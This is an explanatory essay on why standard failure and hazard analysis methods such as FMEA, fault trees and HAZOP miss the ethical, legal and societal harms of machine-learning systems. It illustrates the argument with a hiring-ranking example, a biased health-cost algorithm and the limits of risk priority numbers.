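# Why standard failure analysis falls short for the ethical, legal and societal harms of AI systems

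## What do failure analysis and hazard analysis do, and which harms are at issue?

Failure analysis and hazard analysis are methods for finding danger in a design before it is built. A team starts with a part that might break or an accident that must never happen, and traces the possible effects or causes step by step. The best-known methods come from work on weapons and chemical plants. The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s, according to the American Society for Quality's guide *FMEA*. Bell Labs followed with fault trees in a 1961 study of the Minuteman missile, and Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) at about the same time, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Traditional Hazard Analysis*.

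Researchers have since proposed the same methods for machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. The harms from these systems are often social or ethical rather than physical. For example, a model that helps an employer choose whom to interview can turn away one group of people more often than another, or leave a rejected applicant with no way of learning why. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) argue in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* that FMEA and similar tools can help structure the search for such risks. Whether they are right depends on what the methods assume and which harms they are meant to find.

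### Failure, hazard and harm

A *failure* occurs when a part or function does not meet its specification. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, whether or not anything has failed. *Harm* is damage to a person, a group or society, including damage to rights, opportunities and dignity.

An electric kettle shows how failures, hazards and harms differ. If the heating element burns out, the kettle has failed, but the water just stays cold and there is no hazard. A kettle that works properly is still a hazard when it is full of boiling water and a toddler can reach the cord. The harm is the scald, which happens only if the child pulls the cord. A failure can also produce a hazard, as when the automatic switch sticks and the kettle boils dry and overheats.

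Engineers sometimes make the same point by separating reliability from safety. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the examples of a nail gun without a safety lockout, which is reliable but unsafe, and an aircraft engine that will not start on the ground, which is unreliable but safe. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with the worst conditions outside it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this definition helps designers because they can change the system, for example by shortening a cord, even when they cannot control its surroundings, such as whether a toddler is present.

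### FMEA, and a tool that ranks applicants

In an invented case, an employer receives 1,000 job applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B (men and women, for example, or two ethnic groups). A software tool reads each CV, scores it with a model trained on the employer's past records, and sorts the applicants by score. The employer interviews the applicants with the highest scores.

An FMEA of this tool would start with its functions and then trace the consequences if they failed. The steps below combine ASQ's account with that of Rismani and colleagues.

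1. Assemble a team from different departments and agree on the scope: where the system begins and ends, and how much detail the analysis needs.
2. List the functions, each as a verb and a noun: "read CV", "score applicant", "sort list".
3. For each function, list the *failure modes*, the particular ways in which it can go wrong.
4. Write down the effects of each failure mode and rate their severity, S, from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (catastrophic). If a failure mode has several effects, the worst one sets the rating.
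5. Find the causes and rate how often they are likely to occur, O, from 1 to 10.
6. List the existing controls, such as tests and alarms, and rate the difficulty of detection, D, from 1 to 10.
7. Multiply the ratings to get the *risk priority number*: RPN = S × O × D.
8. Decide what to do about each failure mode, starting with the highest numbers, and then rate it again.

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. A detection rating of 10 has to mean that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure, and the reference publisher EBSCO describes this factor as the unlikelihood of early detection. Rismani and colleagues instead describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, but on that wording, failures that are easier to catch would rank higher.

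Here is an ordinary row for the ranking tool, with invented ratings.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | S | Cause | O | Control | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read CV | Tool cannot read some CV files | Applicant drops out of the ranking | 4 | Some applicants send scanned images | 5 | Error log that staff check daily | 3 | 60 |

An RPN of 60 is modest. In ASQ's own worked example, a manufacturer that packages tablets treats anything above 125 as needing action. But the row also suggests a cheap remedy. The tool could tell applicants at once that it cannot read their file, so that they can send another. If that brings D down from 3 to 1, the RPN falls to 4 × 5 × 1 = 20. Someone who would have lost a chance of a job through a file format now keeps it, and nobody needed a theory of justice to get there. (Multiplying ratings has problems of its own, and a newer FMEA handbook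 has replaced the calculation with a table of action priorities, as Quality Magazine notes.)

Some versions of FMEA use measured probabilities instead of ratings. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of a system with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Adding the two chances gives 2 in 1,000, which would be right if any amplifier failure brought down the system. But experience with this type of amplifier shows that 90% of failures leave it "open", in which case the other amplifier keeps the system running. The remaining 10% are short circuits, which bring down the system by themselves, and a mixed group of failures that the analysts assume do the same, to be on the safe side. The probability that a single amplifier failure brings down the system is therefore 2 × 0.001 × 0.1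 = 0.0002, a tenth of the first estimate. The improvement comes entirely from knowing in advance how amplifiers fail, and in what proportions.

### Fault trees, HAZOP and preliminary hazard analysis

FMEA considers failures one at a time, whereas fault trees show how they combine. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, the *top event*, and traces it back to the faults that would cause it, joining them with AND gates (every input must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). Suppose the top event (T) is an applicant silently going missing from the ranking. This happens when staff overlook an entry in the error log (A) and the file either is a scanned image (B) or arrives damaged (C). In the notation of *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), T = A · (B + C), where the dot means AND and the plus sign means OR. The analysis produces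 the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic faults that cause the top event, which here are {A, B} and {A, C}. If staff overlook one log entry in ten, 2% of files are scans, 1% arrive damaged, and these faults are independent, the cut sets have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001. Together, they would lose about three applicants in 1,000. Since A is in both sets, better log-checking would help more than fixing either file problem. A tree covers only its own top event, and every event in it either happens or does not. That can be enough. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that three trees gave a complete overview of the Minuteman system.

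HAZOP starts from a detailed design and what its designers intended each part to do. A team combines each quantity of interest, such as flow or temperature, with a set of guide words (NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE, OTHER THAN). For "NO" and "flow", the team asks whether there could be no flow, how that might happen, whether the operators would notice, and whether it would be dangerous or merely inefficient. The study produces a list of deviations with their causes, consequences and safeguards. In the ranking tool, a team using "PART OF" would find a failure that the FMEA row above missed, in which the tool reads only the first page of a two-page CV and logs no error. MIT OpenCourseWare credits HAZOP with uncovering complex accidents by simple means, but warns that it depends very heavily on the engineers' judgement and that teams seldom apply the guide words to management or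 organisation.

Preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) comes earliest, ideally before there is a detailed design. The team identifies hazards from experience and checklists, then asks what events could turn each one into an accident and how serious the accident would be. It records the results in a table, which in the simplest format of Vesely and colleagues has four columns: the hazard and its location, its possible effects, the controls, and any remarks. Fuller versions add ratings of severity and likelihood. Engineers often describe PHA as top-down because it considers hazards to people before individual parts. Vesely and colleagues, however, class it as inductive, like FMEA, because the analyst reasons forward from a condition to its consequences. For the ranking tool, a PHA could begin with the entry "suitable applicants do not reach the interview", months before anyone has chosen a model.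 Of the four methods, PHA can most easily include harms that occur without anything breaking, provided that somebody on the team thinks of them.

### Ethical, legal and societal harm

Traditional practice defines which harms the team considers. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for military equipment, commits the department to protecting people from accidental death, injury and occupational illness, and property from accidental destruction or damage. It also covers the environment, as far as is practical. The list does not include the harm to an applicant who is excluded by a biased ranking.

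*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) gives a wider list. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithms and sorts the harms into five kinds.

| Kind of harm | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Inputs or outputs reproduce unjust beliefs about social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns disproportionately many pictures of Black women |
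| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from groups that are already at a disadvantage | A recruitment ranking puts men's CVs above those of other genders |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | An abuser locks a partner out of the internet-connected devices at home |
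| Societal | Systems deepen inequality or destabilise institutions on a large scale | Bots create an illusion of mass agreement and sway votes |

The types of harm overlap. About 80% of the articles yielded more than one, and Shelby and colleagues advise readers to look for several at once. They acknowledge that their list draws on academic work collected up to July 2022, with a mainly Eurocentric outlook, and that having a list can keep people from imagining harms that are not on it. Still, it helps people foresee who or what a technology might hurt, and they observe that a list of the ways a technology fails gives only limited help with this.

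*Ethical harm* means a wrong to a person or group, whether or not any law forbids it. The first four kinds in the table mostly belong here. *Societal harm* matches the fifth kind. According to Shelby and colleagues, people often feel it only indirectly, and it need not arise from a single incident or any one misbehaving system. It can build up through repetition.

*Legal harm* means that a decision violates someone's rights, or denies them reasons or a remedy they are legally owed. The taxonomy has no separate row for it, although wrongful arrests and unreasonable searches appear among the societal harms. One example is the Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI), which used statistical risk profiles to look for benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the system and its legislation were unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights. In the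 passage that Dobbe quotes, the court objected that the legislation gave no information about which objective facts could justify the conclusion that someone posed an increased risk, an objection that would apply even if the software had run exactly as its programmers intended.

A single ranking of applicants could cause all these kinds of harm. Suitable applicants in group B lose interviews, which is an allocative harm. If the law forbids the disparity, or entitles applicants to reasons that the employer cannot give, the harm is also legal. If most employers in a region buy the same tool, the same people may be rejected wherever they apply, which would change the labour market as a whole.

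### What the methods take for granted

The row about unreadable CVs worked well because the case met five conditions that FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and, to a lesser degree, PHA rely on. These conditions are reasonable for a pump, but the harms just described make each one harder to meet.

One condition is that everyone recognises the harm. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend analysing failure rather than success for this reason. People may argue about whether an aircraft that flies fast but carries little is a success, but hardly anyone would dispute that a crash is a failure. Nobody defends losing a CV either. But if the tool reads every file and fills the top of the list with group A, one observer may see discrimination and another an accurate measure of qualifications. Before a team can enter that outcome in a table, somebody has to settle who decides what counts as unfair, and how much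 unfairness is acceptable. The team then has to score the unfairness by severity, likelihood and detectability, and it is doubtful whether that can be done at all.

The analysis also needs a boundary, and Vesely and colleagues use a telephone to show that the right one depends on the problem. If the bell is too quiet, the system is the instrument on the desk, but if there is static on the line, the system extends much further. They also show how a badly chosen boundary can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the analyst considers only events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and adds backups until that probability falls to 1 in a million. Events just outside the boundary, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, now dominate the risk, and the system is a hundred times less safe than the calculation suggests. A boundary drawn around one employer's software leaves out all the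 other employers who use it, which suggests one reason why effects on society as a whole fall outside the analysis.

Failure analysis also assumes that harm results from a chain of events. In MIT OpenCourseWare's worked example, defective bearings stop a crane's motor, which stops the hoist and leaves the load hanging. An engineer can break such a chain at any link. Dobbe, following Leveson, objects that event chains direct attention to technical faults and operators' mistakes and away from the organisation around them. SyRI raises a further difficulty, because the court found that it lacked a justification, and it is hard to treat that lack as an event in a chain. Unlawful decisions and missing accountability are therefore the natural cases for testing this assumption and the risk tables built on it.

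The methods also assume that a system divides into parts. Vesely and colleagues define a system as an interacting collection of "discrete elements", though they knew that dividing the work can cause problems. One of them had once drawn plans for minesweepers in an office with separate sections for hull, wiring and plumbing. When the draughtsmen combined their drawings, a drain blocked the door of the gyro room. Dobbe thinks the problem is more serious with AI. Even if engineers correct the bias in a crime-prediction model, police officers with biased habits will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily, and those arrests then become data for the next model. Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for inadequate control across people, organisations and software together. Whether analysing the whole system of control solves the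 problem or only moves it is a separate question.

Finally, the analysis needs a specification of correct behaviour. HAZOP looks for departures from the designers' intentions. For FMEA, ASQ tells teams to reword a function, if necessary, until each failure mode shows a loss of that function. "Read CV" meets this requirement because anyone can compare the file with what the tool extracted. "Sort list" does too, because the tool either puts the 1,000 applicants in order of their scores or it does not. If it does, the function is intact, even if the first hundred names all belong to group A. Unless the team has included fairness in the list of functions, its FMEA has no row for that outcome. The first question is therefore how a system can do harm when no part of it has failed.

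## How can a system do harm when no part of it has failed?

Safety engineers dealt with such cases long before machine learning. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999, most probably because its software shut off the engines too early. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares this loss with four other spacecraft accidents of the late 1990s. In most of them, the components worked as specified, but their combined behaviour caused the accident.

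### A lander that switched off its engines

Each of the lander's three legs carried a sensor to detect the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only reconstruct the likely sequence of events.

1. About 1,500 metres up, the legs unfolded. The jolt made the sensors give a false touchdown signal, which in tests usually lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
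2. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds. It treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, and stored that result.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown results. It first checked that the sensors were not stuck on, and by then they were quiet. But it did not clear the stored result.
4. The software cut the engines, and the lander fell and hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

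Engineers knew about the false signals. They had written a requirement that the lander as a whole should not use the touchdown data until it was close to the ground, but nobody copied it into the software requirements. The programmers built what their own document described. The MIT engineer Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, therefore concludes that "No single component failed!" The official investigation, JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), states that the software did not behave as intended. Both are right, because the software's written requirements left out something the engineers intended.

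Leveson argues that FMEA and fault trees are not very effective against errors of this kind, because engineers developed them for hardware that wears out at random. Fault trees did a little better than that in the lander's case. According to JPL, a team of more than 50 specialists drew up a fault tree before the landing and listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of loss. After reading the contractor's description of the software and its testing, they had no concerns. After the loss, investigators working from another fault tree found a second design error that code reviews and tests had missed, in the software for switching to a backup receiver. A fault tree can therefore lead people to a design error, but someone still has to question the design to recognize it.

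Engineers usually guard against the failure of a part by adding a spare, a practice that FMEA tends to encourage, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. A spare doesn't help when the design itself is wrong. Leveson recounts that on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the main and backup guidance computers both received the same unexpected input and shut themselves down, as their designers had planned. Similarly, an employer who ran a second copy of the applicant-ranking tool as a check would get the same ranking twice.

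The lander's software could not observe a landing directly, so it had to infer one from a signal. Airliners do something similar. MIT OpenCourseWare describes an aircraft whose computer allowed reverse thrust only if each main landing gear leg carried 6.3 tons and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. At Warsaw, one such aircraft touched down on one wheel first in a crosswind, and its wheels then skidded on water. The aircraft was on the runway but did not meet the computer's conditions, and the pilots could not override them. Machine learning also depends heavily on *proxies*, which are measurable quantities that a model predicts in place of the things that matter.

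### Cost in place of need

A well-known harmful proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, and many organisations use commercial software to choose the patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained medical records and scores from one product for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others with fairly high scores.

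The software worked as specified, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, for example, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

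About $1,800 less a year is spent on the care of a Black patient than on that of a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include poorer patients' difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors, and patients' mistrust of doctors. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient, and making its predictions more accurate does not help.

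Cost was a sensible enough choice because sick people do cost more, insurers already hold the figures, and these programmes exist partly to save money. To find out how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

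The study's more often quoted figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a simulation and do not measure the effect of replacing the proxy. In the simulation, the researchers kept the original scores but swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores.

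### What each method would have recorded

Suppose a team had done an FMEA of this software before the hospital adopted it. The team would naturally list the functions as "read claims", "predict cost" and "rank patients". The table shows a row for "predict cost", and then one the team could have written if it had described the function differently.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control |
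|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict cost | Prediction is too low | Patient misses the programme | Some claims are missing | Compare predicted with actual cost |
| Find sickest patients | Sicker patient scores below a healthier one | Patient misses the programme | Less money goes on the sicker patient's care | Compare illness at equal scores |

The effect on the patient is the same. But the control for "predict cost" would have found no fault in the software, even if the team had run it separately for each race. The team would have arrived at "find sickest patients" only if somebody had objected, while it was still listing functions, that the hospital does not want to know who will be expensive.

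A fault tree depends in the same way on its top event. If the event is "a patient above the cut-off misses the programme", the analyst will trace it to lost claims and computing errors. If it is "a patient who needs the programme misses it", the analyst could also add a branch in which the patient is very ill AND past spending on that patient is low, even though low spending is not a fault in any component. The tree would still describe one patient at a time, and sick people of every race fall below the cut-off. The disparity would appear only if the analyst calculated the probability of the top event separately for Black and white patients, which nothing in the method prompts them to do.

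HAZOP perhaps has the best chance of finding this kind of harm, because it brings together people from different disciplines and makes them ask odd questions. Given the intention "the score matches next year's cost", the guide word LESS prompts the team to consider predictions below the true cost. A nurse on the team might go further and ask whether the true cost could be less than a patient's illness warrants. But the team is looking for deviations, and lower spending on Black patients was how the health system normally worked. MIT OpenCourseWare warns that HAZOP may leave out hazards caused by stable factors, such as this spending pattern.

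With each method, the time to question the proxy is when people write down the function, the top event or the design intention, before the systematic search begins. The applicant-ranking tool has the same weakness. Suppose its training records show whom managers hired in the past, and those managers favoured group A. "Score applicant" then means "predict whom the managers would have hired", and a tool that does this well will favour group A too. The FMEA team will find nothing wrong by checking the predictions against the records.

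### Why a learned model makes this worse

None of this requires machine learning. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would probably have produced a similar disparity. But anybody could have read the clerk's rule and objected to it, which is harder to do with a learned model.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguish verification, which compares a system's behaviour with its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what people want. Both require a specification. With a learned model, developers choose a data set and a training objective, and the specification is whatever these imply. The objective is to minimise the model's errors by some measure, which leaves open how the model should treat any particular case. In the hospital's software, the target,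 total cost, was plain enough for someone to challenge. But nobody wrote down that a Black patient with five chronic conditions should rank alongside a white patient with four. That ranking resulted from past spending, and it came to light only when researchers compared the scores with a different outcome.

Kroll and Berzins see some promise in setting bounds beforehand, so that anything the model learns within them is safe. This could keep a robot arm away from people. But for a ranking of patients or applicants, somebody would first have to decide which rankings are safe, which raises again the question that the proxy had obscured.

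A team also cannot rely on inspecting the parts. A pump's valve and seal each have their own function, but a large neural network has millions of numerical weights that training adjusts together, and an engineer usually cannot assign a function such as "assess diabetes" to any one of them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that the design of a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. There is also not always an offending input to remove. The hospital's software had no access to race, and the disparity came from the cost figures.

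### Could a design FMEA or ISO 21448 cover such cases?

An experienced FMEA practitioner might find this criticism unfair. A design FMEA, unlike one for a manufacturing process, looks for weaknesses in the design itself, and a competent team describes functions by what the customer needs. The correct entry for the software's function would therefore be "Find sickest patients". On this view, the hospital's software did fail, and only a careless specification makes it look otherwise.

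Whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on what somebody wrote down, as the Mars Polar Lander showed. An FMEA can therefore record discrimination as a failure if the team has described the system's function by its purpose. The method guides a team in searching for ways a function could be lost, but gives much less help in finding out that the function is the wrong one. Describing functions by purpose is also easier in a hospital than elsewhere, because doctors broadly agree about who is ill and can measure it. An employer who writes "find the best applicants" may have nothing to check the scores against except the opinions of the managers who produced the training records.

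The car industry has gone further, with a standard specifically for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Dobbe describes a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway. Investigators found that the car's control system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path, so missing it was not a malfunction. The standard, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses this type of hazard. It covers incomplete specifications, sensors and algorithms that are not good enough for real conditions, and foreseeable misuse. Developers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then use analysis and testing to reduce the hazardous ones, including those that nobody had thought of.

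ISO 21448 shows that safety engineers look for more than broken parts. The standard would be harder to apply to the hospital's software, though, because the software's hazards are harder to notice. If a car fails to detect a lorry, it crashes or its driver has to grab the wheel, so enough driving will expose many of the problems. A patient whom the software passes over goes home and looks like everybody else below the cut-off. Scoring another million patients would have revealed nothing unless somebody had compared their illnesses by race. The standard also concerns physical injury. That might include harm to a patient who misses treatment, but an employer would have to decide to count lost interviews as a harm.

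### Did AI researchers choose the wrong methods?

Khlaaf argues instead that FMEA targets defects in components and belongs inside a broader analysis of the whole system. Engineers can use FMEA on hardware because they know what each part is for and have measured how often it fails at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and will recur until somebody changes the design. If Khlaaf is right, researchers who use FMEA without the broader analysis and find that it misses ethical harms have learned little about safety engineering.

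Khlaaf also thinks that AI researchers misuse the word "safety" when they apply it to systems that do what their makers intend, or that share human values. Engineers would call those system requirements. Safety concerns harm to others, including harm that follows from the intention itself, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. The system requirement for the hospital's software was to rank patients by expected cost. A separate safety requirement might have been that patients with equal scores should be about equally ill, whatever their race. The software would have met the first requirement and broken the second, so there would have been no need to argue about whether it had failed.

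Khlaaf's useful distinction between methods for components and methods for systems supports the case against relying on FMEA alone, but it is less sharp than Khlaaf suggests. JPL reports that engineers carried out a system-level FMEA on the Mars Polar Lander and ranked how critical each failure was. And the framework that Khlaaf recommends as a starting point is the US military's *System Safety* standard, whose list of harms goes no further than injury and damage to property or the environment. Khlaaf therefore builds on an earlier adaptation that adds new categories of harm, but acknowledges that it gives no clear method for finding hazards across many different applications.

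To supply one, Khlaaf borrows the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars, where it is a written description of the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. Khlaaf's version for AI has standard headings, including the people a model makes predictions about and protected characteristics such as race. Assessors have to consider every heading, even those where they see no risk. At the hospital, they would have had to consider race before anybody suspected a problem. They would still have had to think of comparing the scores with illness, because comparing them with cost would have reassured them. They would also have had to decide how large a gap to accept, and Khlaaf concedes that engineers cannot quantify the ethical failures of learned models as they do the failures of industrial control systems.

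## Can unfairness be scored by severity, likelihood and detectability?

An FMEA team that lists fairness as a function must then rate unfairness for severity, likelihood and detectability. Suppose the applicant-ranking team adds the failure mode "tool ranks qualified applicants from group B too low". In the latest hiring round, the employer interviewed 120 of the 600 applicants from group A and 56 of the 400 from group B. Team members who all know these figures can still disagree about every rating.

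### Whose loss counts as severe

FMEA's severity scales often rate a failure by how much it affects the customer. On the scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, slight annoyance rates 2 or 3, some dissatisfaction rates 4 to 6, and a product that does not work at all rates 7 or 8. The customer for a tool that ranks job applicants is the employer, who still fills the vacancies and may notice nothing wrong. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes a broader practice, in which teams list the effects on the factory, the customer and the end user. But the end user of the ranking tool is a recruiter, so this list still leaves out the applicant who loses an interview.

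A team can include the applicant when it rates severity. Since the worst effect sets the rating, the applicant's loss would then outweigh the employer's mild inconvenience. But the team still has to decide how bad that loss is. Missing one interview is a small setback for someone with five others lined up, but a serious one for someone who has been out of work for a year. Barsalou's example of a 10 is a failure that endangers a person without warning, and a lost chance of a job falls somewhere between that and customer annoyance.

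Averaging the effect over all applicants hides the harm to group B. If the employer had interviewed both groups at the overall rate of 17.6%, group B would have had about 70 interviews instead of 56, and group A about 106 instead of 120. Group B is about 14 interviews short and group A is about 14 ahead, so the average effect on the 1,000 applicants is zero. A team that rates the effect on a typical applicant will miss the harm unless it also looks at group B separately.

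### How often a biased rule goes wrong

Occurrence ratings suit things that fail occasionally. The University of Idaho reproduces two published scales that define each rating as one occurrence in a given number of events. On one scale, a 2 means one in 100,000, a 7 means one in 25, and a 10 means at least one in two. This makes sense for pump seals, because an engineer can count how many have leaked.

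A biased rule is systematic, like the software failures that Khlaaf describes, and the tool applies it to every applicant. The team therefore has to choose what to count, and the choice decides the rating:

- If the event is a hiring round, the tool may put group B at a disadvantage every time, which rates 10.
- If the event is an application from group B, 14 lost interviews in 400 is about one in 28, which rates about 7.
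- If the event is the development of a model, the developers may think it highly unlikely that theirs learned a bias at all, which rates 2.

The last of these describes how confident the developers are rather than a frequency, because this model either has the bias or does not. The two scales also differ. A rating of 5 means one in 500 on the first and one in 10,000 on the second, so the number means little unless the reader knows which scale the team used.

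### What a rejected applicant can see

An applicant who is denied an interview sees only their own rejection. To suspect discrimination, the applicant would need to know how the tool treated similar people from group A, and only the employer or the vendor could find that out. Even they may not know why the tool gave someone a particular score. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she warns that AI screening systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

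Factory inspection checks items one at a time. The University of Idaho's scale for manufacturing gives its best detection rating to automatic inspection of every item, with routine calibration and maintenance. An employer could do the equivalent by having a recruiter check every rejected CV. The recruiter might find each rejection reasonable, because most CVs have some weakness, and still miss that the tool rejects group A applicants less often for the same weaknesses. As with the hospital's software, people can detect this only by comparing the groups, which requires a record of which group each person belongs to.

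Such records depend on law and policy as much as on the tool. Since 1966, large US companies had reported the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, and the EEOC used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The reports covered workers and not rejected applicants, so they could give only an indirect warning about a ranking tool. Losing that warning is still a reason to raise the tool's detection rating, even if the tool itself hasn't changed.

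Detection is easier to rate when each error is visible by itself. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi argue in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) that hospitals can use FMEA and fault trees on a clinical workflow that includes machine learning, much as they already do for radiotherapy equipment with many parts. In their example, a model outlines the liver on CT scans, and barely visible changes to a scan can spoil the outline. A doctor who views the outline over the original scan can see that it is wrong.

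### From 40 to 810

Two competent teams could therefore look at the same tool and fill in the row like this.

| Rating | Lower score, and the reason | Higher score, and the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5: the employer misses a few good candidates | 9: applicants lose a livelihood, and the employer may be breaking the law |
| Occurrence | 2: the developers removed names and gender from the training data, so a bias is unlikely | 10: if the bias is there, it affects every round |
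| Detection | 4: the vendor compares the groups' scores before each release | 9: the vendor never tests this employer's applicants, and applicants cannot compare themselves with others |
| RPN | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 | 9 × 10 × 9 = 810 |

The higher score is twenty times the lower one. If the teams had used the threshold from ASQ's tablet-packaging example, which required action on any score above 125, one would have stopped work on the tool and the other would have moved on to the next row.

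While both teams are in the room, the scores only need to start a discussion, and a gap this wide is useful because it shows the teams what to argue about. But the form that reaches a manager has a single number in the last column, and the manager cannot tell from a 40 that the team counted the employer's loss and left out the applicant's.

### What goes wrong when teams multiply ranks

Even if the teams agree on every rating, the RPN can still put the rows in the wrong order. Say the tool rejects everyone who mentions a disability. The team rates this 9 for severity, but only 2 for occurrence, because few applicants mention one, and 2 for detection, because a simple test would expose it. The tool also sends some acknowledgement emails late, which the team rates 3, 4 and 4. The disability row gets 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 and the email row gets 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, so the late emails rank higher.

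The ratings are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were. On the first University of Idaho scale, raising the rating from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN and represents a tenfold rise in frequency, from one in a million to one in 100,000. Raising it from 5 to 10 also doubles the RPN, but the frequency rises 250-fold, from one in 500 to one in two.

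*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" and lists this problem along with three others. The scale has gaps, because multiplying three ratings can give only 120 different results, with none between 900 and 1,000. Very different failures can share a number. In Barsalou's example, failures rated 10 × 6 × 2 and 2 × 6 × 10 both score 120, although the first threatens life or limb and customers would barely notice the second. Small changes in a rating have uneven effects. One more point for detection adds 4 to the RPN if severity and occurrence are both 2, but 81 if they are both 9.

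Engineers have long known about these flaws and have proposed many repairs. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures directly from the team's qualitative ratings, without converting them into numbers. But *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024) still lists treating ranks as quantities among FMEA's weaknesses.

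The car industry made the most widely adopted change. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the multiplication with a look-up table. The team finds its combination of ratings in the table and reads off an *action priority* of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection. A High priority requires action or a written justification for doing nothing, while a Low priority requires neither. Barsalou stresses that the result is a priority for action, not a measure of risk.

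To compare the two systems, Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings. Of the 3,199 rated High, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a company that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have missed them. Barsalou needed a cut-off for the comparison but advises companies against using one. The table also separates the two failures that share an RPN of 120, rating the dangerous one High and the trivial one Low, but it helps less with the ranking tool.

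| Row | S | O | D | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool cannot read some CV files | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | Low |
| Tool rejects applicants who mention a disability | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 | Low |
| Tool sends acknowledgements late | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | Low |
| Tool ranks group B too low, lower scores | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 | Low |
| Tool ranks group B too low, higher scores | 9 | 10 | 9 | 810 | High |

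The disability row now ranks the same as the late emails, not above them. The new table corrects the arithmetic, but the ratings that go into it are as doubtful as before, so it cannot settle the argument about group B. Even if both teams agreed on 9 for severity and 4 for detection, an occurrence rating of 2 would make the row Low and a rating of 10 would make it High.

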